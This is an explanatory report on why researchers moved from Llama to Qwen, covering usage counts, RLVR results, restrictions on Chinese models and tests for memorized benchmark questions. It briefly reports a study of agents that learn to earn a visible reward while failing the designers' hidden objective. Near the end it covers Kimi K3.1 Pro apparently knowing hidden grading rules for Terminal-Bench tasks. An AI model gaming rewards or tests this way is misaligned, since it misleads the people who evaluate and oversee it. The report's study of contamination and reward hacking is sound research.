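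Counts of derivatives have the opposite bias, because they overcount the models people train most often. A group may upload twenty checkpoints from a single paper, and companies and hobbyists upload many more. So Llama can lead in mentions while Qwen leads in derivatives, and both figures can be right. Qwen also leads in Dunivin's count of papers, but by much less. Its share of new derivatives was more than six times Llama's, while its share of papers was 2.6 times Llama's among papers that used one family and 1.5 times among those that used several.

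*Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?* (Wolf and Ríos, 2026) ranks the organisations whose models and datasets appeared in the 6,524 papers listed in 2025 on Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a curated list of new research. Qwen came second with 9.7%, behind OpenMed, a medical AI project, with 10.4%. Google was 20th for models. These shares appear to depend on how many different models an organisation has published, not how many papers used them, which would explain why OpenMed came first. They are very weak evidence of how many studies start from Qwen.

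### Use inside and outside China

A large part of the shift to Qwen happened in China. For papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimated the probability that a paper used an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, adjusting for publication date and field. Between 2023 and 2026, this probability rose from 2.2% to 37.1% for papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution, and from 0.3% to 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Chinese models have therefore spread abroad too, but researchers in China use them about four times as often.

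These estimates are least reliable for Qwen. Dunivin took authors' affiliations from a public database, which often lacks them for recent papers. Of the papers from 2026 that used only Qwen, 39.5% had a known country for the first or last author.

WIRED looked at use across borders in more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), which rounds WIRED's results, Qwen was part of more than 60 papers with American authors, and Llama, an American model, was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions. These figures show that researchers in each country used models from the other, but not which model either country preferred, because they leave out American papers that used Llama and Chinese papers that used Qwen.

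### Kimi and GLM

Few people train Kimi or GLM. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models had 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Qwen alone had 69%. That leaves about one percentage point for all other Chinese developers combined, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects that used the same project's data, compared the adoption of the newer developers' models, including Kimi and GLM, to "a rounding error".

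In Dunivin's count, only 19 papers in the first half of 2026 used Kimi alone, out of more than 16,000 that used a single model family. Another 1,382 used Kimi alongside other models. Dunivin doesn't list GLM separately, so papers that used it are presumably counted under "other" open-weight models.

Kimi and GLM are popular for their size. By late May 2026, Kimi-K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads and a compressed version of GLM-5 had 7.9 million, and both were among the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same number of days after release. GLM-5 scored about 20 after 30 days, and Kimi-K2.5 scored 9.55 after 90 days. GLM-4.7 stayed below 1. Downloads in this size class are still low compared with those of the much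 smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had 175 million by the same date.

Kimi and GLM are too large for most academic groups to train. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four graphics cards, most commonly Nvidia's A100, which has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-4.5 takes up 710 gigabytes and needs nine such cards to hold it, while Kimi K2 takes up 2 terabytes and needs 25. Training requires additional memory for intermediate results.

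The median is somewhat uncertain because only about one paper in six states how many GPUs its authors used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed authors, and 46% of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more than they reported. Even a group with twice the median number of GPUs couldn't load GLM-4.5 without compressing it.

Researchers mostly use these models as test subjects. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), researchers trained small models of 107 million parameters on logic problems to learn which mix of training questions works best. They then gave the same test to well-known models, with three worked examples in each prompt. Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got the best overall scores, which were very close, and nearly all the models were much better at deduction than at reasoning backwards from an outcome to its cause. The evidence about training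 came from the small models, while Kimi and GLM helped show that the gap between deduction and backward reasoning also occurs in large commercial models.

The CAISI and Holistic AI evaluations described in the previous section used GLM and Kimi in the same way. Some studies may use them in other roles, such as writing training examples for a smaller model or grading its answers. Dunivin's definition of use covers both roles, so the 1,401 studies in the collection that used Kimi in early 2026 include any that used it in these ways, and there are probably far fewer of those. Hosted services can also fine-tune a large model for a group, which spares it the cost of the hardware, and the 1,401 would include any papers that did this with Kimi.

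Companies have more money for this kind of work. Interconnects reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model.

Qwen can therefore fairly be called a "common base", but the term is misleading for Kimi and GLM, which academics often test but seldom train. Dunivin expects more papers to use Kimi K2.6 and later versions over the coming year, because published research lags behind model releases. Most of those papers will probably test the models rather than train them, since Kimi K3 needs almost three times as much memory as K2.

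## Why researchers moved from Llama to Qwen

Meta's first LLaMA models came in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, they quickly became research defaults, partly because they fitted on popular graphics cards. Qwen later had the same advantage. Researchers also had other reasons to switch, some of which affect what their results can show. Choosing Qwen because an experiment works on it can make a finding look more general than it is, while choosing it for its size does little harm.

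### Sizes, licences and Llama 4

Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, including 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each with a base checkpoint, while the text-only Llama 3 models jump from 8 billion to 70 billion. The closer spacing helps a group find the largest model its hardware can train. It also lets the group repeat an experiment at several sizes with models from the same developer, trained in roughly the same way.

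*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to study agents that learn to earn a visible reward while doing badly on a hidden score of what the designers wanted. Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum in every test environment. The researchers could therefore attribute the gap between the reward and the hidden score to training rather than to the starting model.

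Llama 4, released in April 2025, had no small models. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025) points out that the smallest has 109 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter it needs three 80-gigabyte GPUs to load. Later that month Alibaba released Qwen3 in sizes down to 0.6 billion parameters, and Lambert wrote that Qwen was now the default. Qwen's share of new derivatives had been rising since September 2024, so Llama 4 can't have started the shift, but it left researchers who wanted a newer small model from Meta without one.

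Licences probably mattered less to universities than to companies. Interconnects calls Llama's licence restrictive and says users may need legal advice on whether they comply, whereas Qwen and other Chinese developers mostly adopted simpler open-source licences. But Llama had built its lead under its own licence, and the two most detailed comparisons of Qwen and Llama, described below, both used Qwen2.5-3B even though Alibaba released it under a research licence.

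### Shared recipes and earlier results

Once a few groups had published working code and data for Qwen, others could save time by reusing them. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took its training questions from a file that Zeng and colleagues had published with SimpleRL-Zoo. The file's name includes "qwen" and the difficulty levels 3 to 5. Wang and colleagues also used these questions, which had been prepared for Qwen, to train Llama.

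Researchers also need to compare their results with published ones, and most published RLVR results use Qwen. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported results on Qwen3 that differed from earlier ones on Qwen2.5-32B. To learn whether the models or the code caused the difference, the researchers reran the older model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. They matched and then exceeded the earlier results.

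Before any training, Qwen2.5 solved close to 40% of the tasks in one test set, while the Qwen3 models solved under 10%. The researchers attribute the gap to Qwen3's very long reasoning. GRPO quickly made the Qwen3 models' answers less varied, but not Qwen2.5's. The choice of starting model can therefore change how a training algorithm behaves, even among models from the same developer.

Llama often has a secondary role in this literature. *BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on stabilising RLVR, ran its main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as one of three extra models to check robustness.

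### Why Qwen improves where Llama does not

Groups working on RLVR may have moved to Qwen mainly because the training worked on it. Wang and colleagues write that successful attempts to repeat DeepSeek's result on smaller models were "overwhelmingly limited" to the Qwen family. To find out why, they ran the same GRPO recipe on Qwen2.5-3B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Base, sampling 16 answers per question with a limit of 4,096 tokens each.

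Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer during training, and its scores rose substantially on both easy and hard mathematics benchmarks. Llama's answers grew to the length limit. It typically wrote the box for the final answer first and then repeated itself until it was cut off. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

The difficulty of the questions may explain part of this. Llama-3.2-3B solved only 7.4% of MATH-500 before training, and GRPO learns nothing from a question if every sampled answer is wrong. If each of Llama's answers had a 7.4% chance of being right, about 29% of the groups of 16 answers would contain no right answer. The real share was probably higher, because the training questions came from MATH's harder levels. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why Llama gave its answer before doing any reasoning.

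Wang and colleagues then changed Llama's mid-training and left the reinforcement learning almost unchanged. In their first experiments they gave Llama 20 billion more tokens of text, varying the mixture each time:

- High-quality mathematical web pages helped a great deal. A different mathematical collection, FineMath-4plus, helped only slightly, and Llama's answers still ballooned.
- Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions brought no further gain after reinforcement learning. Long solutions, of a kind that may include reflection and backtracking, brought large gains but made training unstable.
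- Making 1% of the mixture ordinary instruction-following data made the short solutions useful. It did not cure the instability from the long ones, which the researchers reduced with a more detailed prompt and a length limit that rose in stages.

They also compared checkpoints after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. The last two scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint scored higher afterwards. A base model's benchmark score therefore doesn't fully predict how much it will gain from RLVR.

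For the full recipe, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then split the model into three branches. They trained each branch on 20 billion more tokens, one with long solutions, one with short solutions and one with both. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter versions before any reinforcement learning.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
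| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| Branch with long solutions | 56.1% | 25.8% |
| Branch with both | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| Branch with short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% |

The long branch scored lowest of the three before reinforcement learning, but afterward it did best and matched Qwen2.5-3B. The other two branches scored slightly lower, mostly on the harder benchmarks.

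This is good evidence that data from late in pretraining can make a model respond to RLVR. It is weaker evidence about Qwen, because nobody outside Alibaba can check whether Qwen2.5's data was similar. Some of the added solutions came from datasets built on GSM8K and MATH, two of the benchmarks in the comparison, and others came from a stronger reasoning model. Llama may have caught up partly by imitating that model and by becoming familiar with this kind of question. The researchers leave achieving this without a stronger model's reasoning to future work.

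### Reasoning habits that Qwen already has

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game that needs very little mathematical knowledge. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps with PPO. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. It finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%, a gap that their starting accuracy can't explain.

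Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to look for four habits in the models' answers: checking intermediate results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Even Llama-3.1-70B, more than 20 times as large, rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that appear in some of a model's successful answers.

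The researchers tested whether the habits cause the improvement by briefly fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. Llama then matched Qwen during reinforcement learning, and did equally well when the example solutions had the habits but reached wrong answers. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama's score stayed at 30 to 35%. After fine-tuning on empty reasoning, Qwen stopped trying the habits and did worse in training.

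Those examples all came from the game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They used a larger Qwen model to find web documents that displayed the habits and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. For comparison, they had it rewrite documents that lacked the habits in the same format. After training on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, while the second set helped little. Because both sets had the same format, it is unlikely that Llama improved just by copying Qwen's style.

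Wang and colleagues used more than 26,000 times as much text in their full recipe. The two studies are compatible if the habits are enough for a puzzle with simple arithmetic, but competition problems also require mathematical knowledge that Llama-3.2-3B lacked. Qwen's pretraining probably supplied both the habits and the knowledge, which is a plausible explanation for why it responds. Neither study rules out that Qwen had also seen some of the benchmark questions. That would raise its mathematics scores but is unlikely to explain its success at Countdown.

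### How authors justify the choice

Many papers give only general reasons for choosing a model. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which trains models to use tools less wastefully, describes Qwen2.5 as strong on many benchmarks, available in various sizes, and a foundation for specialised variants. It describes Llama 3.1 in almost the same terms, and neither description connects the model's properties to the paper's research question.

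In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) justify their choice much more carefully. They give a model the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, along with an output, and ask for several inputs that would produce that output. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 90% of problems like those in training, mostly by working backwards through the function. On harder problems it often fell back on guessing whole strings, and it scored only 6% when the input and output differed in length.

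Their appendix explains why they used this model. They tried two others on the same task:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar kind of problem after reinforcement learning. Its failures on harder problems would mostly have shown that it couldn't do the task at all.
- Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after just 20 training steps, which left too little room to watch it acquire a strategy.

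In their view, the starting model is part of the experimental design, because one that is too weak or too strong hides the effect. This reasoning is sound when the goal is to show that an effect can happen. A biologist studying how bacteria develop drug resistance would also avoid strains that die at once or are already resistant.

The objection is that choosing the model family that responds to training selects for positive results. Suppose ten groups each test a different training method, and every method helps only models that already check their own work. All ten see gains on Qwen and none on Llama. If each group honestly judges Llama too weak and drops it, readers see ten successful methods and can't tell that all of them depend on this behavior.

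This objection applies less to Pang and Wang than to researchers promoting a new method. They excluded models for their scores on familiar problems, before the question of harder ones arose, and they published the excluded scores. Their main finding is also a failure of RLVR. But they repeated the experiment on the same Qwen model, with new random seeds and another set of functions. This shows that the result is stable for that model, but it is little evidence about others. One run took about a day on eight H100 graphics cards, so testing Llama on a version with easier functions looks feasible.

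### Distrust and restrictions

Some potential users avoid Qwen because it comes from China. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) quotes Lambert's view that people greatly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek for this reason, even on their own machines. Downloaded weights can't send data to China, but the worry is that outsiders who haven't seen the training data can't rule out hidden flaws in the code a model writes or a political slant in its answers. Willison notes that Qwen3 has built-in opinions about Taiwan.

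Qwen's undisclosed training data is a reason for researchers to prefer an open-data model such as OLMo, but hardly a reason to go back to Llama, because Meta hasn't published Llama's training data either.

Formal restrictions have mostly targeted DeepSeek. In August 2025 the University of Idaho told employees to stop using its models and delete any they had downloaded. *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025) cites US Department of Energy rules that ban DeepSeek, including its open weights, on equipment bought with the department's money. Researchers could previously use DeepSeek in approved projects, according to *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (The Argonaut, 2025). Ewart, the university's head of information technology, told the student newspaper that the risk concerned data entered into the online service. That risk doesn't arise when a group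 runs the weights itself. The memo allows limited exceptions and doesn't name Qwen.

Texas has gone further, adding 26 companies in January 2026 to its list of prohibited technologies for state agencies and employees, for a total of 50, according to Caixin Global's *Texas Doubles Down on China Tech Ban* (2026). The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* includes Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the additions. A related order directs public universities as well as agencies to keep risky foreign technology out of state operations, according to the University of Houston's *Prohibited Technologies*. The list names companies, not individual models, so a Texas professor who wants to train Qwen on a university cluster would be wise to ask permission first.

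On 20 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. The order does not affect private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026). It also covers outside products developed using DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It could therefore affect federal scientists who use the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, but not those who use Alibaba's originals.

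In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to a list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The list mainly affects defence contracts and doesn't forbid anyone to download a model, though it may make groups with military funding cautious. A trade blacklisting would be more serious. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government panel approved one for DeepSeek and others, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor blacklisted their developers for copying American ones (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

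American companies have lobbied against broad limits. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter citing research as one reason to keep downloadable models available, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

China could also restrict supply. Since June 2026, officials in Beijing have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, in talks that involve Alibaba and Zhipu. They had not reached a decision when Gradient Flow reviewed the reports in *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The small models that universities train would probably face the lightest rules, and researchers already have copies of the Qwen2.5 weights.

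## Tests for memorized benchmark questions

Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not its training text, so nobody outside the company can search that text for benchmark questions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) explains that an auditor who has the training text can simply look for documents that contain a test question or share runs of words with it. Most developers of open-weight models disclose too little for that, so outsiders have to examine the model's output. If a model is given only the beginning of a test question and completes it word for word, the question was probably in its training text.

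### Completing a question from its opening

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this partial-prompt test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each benchmark question without the chat template, the fixed markers that format input as a conversation. The model then continued the text, always choosing its most probable next token.

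One MATH-500 question opens with "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given this opening, Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", which is exactly how the question ends. It then gave the right answer, 7, the number of divisors of 24 that are greater than 1. The opening doesn't mention powers or the number 24, so mathematical skill alone could not have produced this ending. Llama-3.1-8B instead made up a question about the divisors of n and answered it.

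Wu and colleagues scored the continuations in three ways:

- Exact match is the share of questions for which the model reproduces the missing text word for word.
- ROUGE-L measures partial overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The usual version doubles the length of that sequence and divides it by the combined length of the two texts.
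- Partial-prompt answer accuracy is the share of cut questions for which the continuation contains the correct final answer.

ROUGE-L can give a high score to a completion that changes the question. If the missing text is "What is the area of the shaded region?" and the model writes "What is the area of the shaded triangle?", seven of the eight words match, so the score is 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875.

The table shows exact-match scores when the prompt contained 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Alibaba's base model specialised for mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B is its general base model of the same size. The AMC questions come from the American Mathematics Competitions, a qualifying round for AIME.

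| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of 273 MATH-500 questions, while Llama reproduced the endings of 19. When given only the first 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of the questions and Llama completed 0.6%.

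The benchmarks from 2025 serve as controls. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so its training text can't have included a contest held the following February. If Qwen were just good at guessing how competition questions end, it would have completed some of the new ones too. The two AIME contests are the closest comparison because the format barely changes from year to year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025. Thirty questions is a small sample, but the result on the much larger MATH-500 supports the same conclusion. Qwen's results on MinervaMath, which came out in 2022, show that it had not memorized every old benchmark.

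The answers are harder to interpret than the completions. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.4%. But this Llama base model answered just 1.6% correctly when given the whole questions, so it could hardly have done well on fragments. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison. Its score fell from 43.6% on whole questions to 15.0% on fragments, about a third of the original, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell from 72.2% to 53.6%, about three quarters. The Instruct model's 15.0% suggests that some MATH questions can be answered without their endings, or that it has memorized a few as well.

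Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 AIME 2024 questions correctly whether it saw 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each question. When it answered correctly from part of a question, its response contained a coherent solution, sometimes with Python code that it never ran. Wu and colleagues think the training text included web pages with the benchmark questions and worked solutions.

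Most academic studies that start from a general Qwen model face a milder version of this problem. The run by Zeng and colleagues described earlier started from Qwen2.5-7B, which reproduced the endings of 106 MATH-500 questions. Reinforcement learning added 68 correct answers on the same benchmark. There are enough memorized questions to account for the gain, but the test can't show whether they did.

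### False alarms

A model can also complete a question it has never seen if the ending is easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing seven open-weight models on MATH-500 and the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. The 2026 contest took place after all seven models were released, so any completion of its questions is a false alarm. The 2025 contest is a slightly less reliable control, because three of the models came out after it and similar versions of some questions were already online.

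False alarms depended mostly on how much text was missing. Cutting MATH-500 questions at 60% removes eight words or fewer from 36% of them. Anand counted a question as memorized if ROUGE-L reached 0.75. By that rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had memorized 31.5% of the questions with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. All seven models showed this pattern.

Before the experiment, Anand predicted that stock phrases common to many questions would explain at least 30% of these results, but they explained only 21%. More often, the question's own opening made its ending predictable, for example when the last words repeated a quantity that the question had already defined.

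Exact match was much more reliable. When the models saw 40% or 60% of each AIME question, none of them completed any question word for word. At 80% they completed 8.6%, probably because many AIME questions end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and only that request remains. Anand's results therefore support the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues found at a 60% cut. Their 65.8% at an 80% cut is less reliable. At that cut Llama-3.1-8B also completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench.

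Average ROUGE-L scores need a baseline even when models see 60% of each question. On LiveMathBench, no model completed a question, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 33 out of 100 and Llama averaged 32.

To separate memory from guessing, Anand compared each model with models from other families on the same question. A result counted as specific to a model only if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 and the median for the other families was below 0.5. This reduced the share of MATH-500 questions counted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and for Ai2's Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from 8.0% to 1.6%. The remaining 11.4% is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorized questions, since other models could not guess those endings. The comparison probably undercounts memorized questions, though, because it cannot distinguish a question that several families memorized from one that they could all guess.

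### What the test misses

A model can pass the partial-prompt test and still have trained on the questions. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model completed 2.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, compared with 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was built from. Anand points out that a distilled model may lose the exact wording of a question but keep the benefit of having seen it. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the further training may have erased some of the memory itself.

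Many studies start from R1-Distill models. Finding no memorized questions in a distilled model is only weak evidence that the underlying Qwen model wasn't trained on them, so researchers should test the parent as well.

Exposure doesn't always produce exact recall. Anand searched OLMo 2's published training text for a run of 15 words from the middle of each MATH-500 question and found it for 183 of the 346 questions that were long enough. But Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, gave the partial-prompt test to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and saw no sign of memorization. If that model trained on the same text, the test missed a lot of real exposure. The median was three occurrences, which may have been too few for OLMo 2 to memorize the questions.

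Exact match also can't detect questions that a model has read only in paraphrase, a particular risk with Qwen2.5's synthetic pretraining text. Answer accuracy might detect them, but a model sometimes gets a number right by accident. Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer to one AIME 2025 fragment after faulty reasoning.

The test also requires a model that will continue the text. *KMMMU* (2026), a paper on a Korean benchmark of questions with images, gave three leading commercial models the first 35% of each question. The models mostly didn't try to continue the text faithfully, so their failure to reproduce the questions is weak evidence that the questions weren't in their training data. Developers train chat models to respond to a message, and the start of a question looks like an incomplete message.

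Yan and colleagues tried an approach that doesn't depend on exact wording. They used a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that had received reinforcement learning with spurious rewards (rewards that don't track correctness). They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise questions whose answers seemed to come from memory. When the classifier flagged a question, they halved the activity of 50 neurons linked to that signal.

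The classifier fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before the reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and damping the neurons turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones. It never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 questions or on 100 LiveMathBench questions. This is good evidence that some of the new correct answers came from memory. But 109 of the 128 answers stayed correct, so either the memorized answers are also stored elsewhere in the network or many of the improvements had another cause.

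Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, mainly because scores on it rose sharply after spurious-reward training. Completion tests don't support this conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed one of the 272 questions at a 60% cut, and Anand's seven models completed at most 0.4%. The training text could contain paraphrased copies of the questions, but the scores could also have risen for reasons unrelated to memorization.

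### Are newer Qwen models cleaner?

Wu and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3. The table shows exact match at a 60% cut.

| Qwen3 size | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, post-trained | AMC, base | AMC, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 21.8% | 5.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 5.8% | 41.0% | 0% |
| 14 billion | 43.6% | 7.4% | 48.2% | 0% |

The Qwen3 base models are no less contaminated than Qwen2.5. The 8-billion-parameter model completed 32.0% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 21.2% for the general Qwen2.5-7B and 54.6% for the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Larger models reproduced more, as expected if they were trained on similar text and had more capacity to memorize it. None of the Qwen3 models completed a question from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench at this cut.

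The post-trained models appear almost uncontaminated by the same measure, but they learned from the same pretraining text, and their answers still suggest some memorization. The post-trained 14-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer to 24.8% of the MATH-500 fragments, though it reproduced the endings of only 7.4%. Some of those correct answers may come from skill at guessing what a question will ask, since the model solves 74% of the complete questions.

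This probably explains why other studies of Qwen3 found weaker signs. Yan and colleagues, two of whom work at Alibaba, reported that Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both completed more of a question when given more of it, while Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 showed no such trend. But spurious-reward training changed Qwen3-8B's completions less than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. They suggest that Qwen3 had been trained on fewer of the questions or relied on them less. Qwen3-8B is a general model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a mathematics specialist, so the difference doesn't show that Alibaba had cleaned its data between the two generations.

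Anand's results for two small post-trained Qwen3 models were about the same as for Olmo 3. After the comparison with other families, only 0.6% of MATH-500 looked memorized for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. These figures alone don't show that Qwen3 is safe to use with MATH-500, because most RLVR studies train base models, and the 4-billion-parameter base model that Wu and colleagues tested completed more than a fifth of the benchmark.

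Wu, Yan and Anand did not test Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 or Qwen4, so their results can't show whether Alibaba's latest small models have memorized fewer benchmark questions. A group that plans to train one of these models can check first with the partial-prompt test, which needs only the weights and 500 short completions and takes very little compute compared with a training run. Sensible precautions are to test the base checkpoint where Alibaba has released one, show the model no more than the first 60% of each question, and include questions from a contest held after the model's release.

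### Letting the model write past its answer

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorized questions without showing the model any part of the questions it is checking for. A base model is given several solved examples followed by one test question. After answering, it often continues the pattern by writing another question in the same format. Researchers normally cut the output off at that point, but Qin and colleagues let it run to a length limit and compared everything the model wrote with the rest of the benchmark's test set.

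Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base gave the clearest result. After solving one task from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, it wrote out the next four problems in order with their official solutions, and reproduced the original's typo "examble". On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches.

Qin and colleagues count a question as leaked only if the model reproduces all of it, along with any answer options or accompanying passage and the official answer. They ignore differences in capital letters and spacing but reject paraphrases. They then calculate what they call an Anti-Hack score, which is the benchmark score with every leaked question marked wrong. They tested four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks:

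| Base model | Developer | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.21 to 17.21 under Anti-Hack scoring, which moves it from first place to last. The Anti-Hack score is a deliberately low estimate, because it also removes credit for questions the model could have solved without having seen them. ERNIE's true score on comparable new questions probably lies between the two.

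A complete match doesn't always mean that a model memorized the question. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of this benchmark. Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence of contamination, but they still deduct them from the Anti-Hack average. WinoGrande accounts for about half a point of the 1.5 that DeepSeek's model loses.

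The strict rule can also miss a leak. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but has more thorough tests and some different official solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% under the strict rule, which also requires the matching solution.

Qin and colleagues did not test a Qwen model, and their method might not detect the kind of memorization that Wu and colleagues found. All four models scored zero on MATH-500 under the strict rule. The continuation test works best when a model was trained on a benchmark as a single file, because each question is then followed by the next. A model trained on the same questions from scattered web pages, as Wu and colleagues think Qwen was, might have memorized them all and still not produce the next question in the benchmark. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches doesn't prove that a model's training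 data is clean.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Contamination can also enter during post-training. R40 Research found signs of this in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment. The experiment uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works on command-line tasks and hidden programs check the results. The model never sees these programs, so it shouldn't know any rule that appears only in them.

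One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden checks use, though the task doesn't mention any. They gave both K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3, one attempt at each task and used an automatic judge to look for such rules:

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
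|---|---|---|
| While solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

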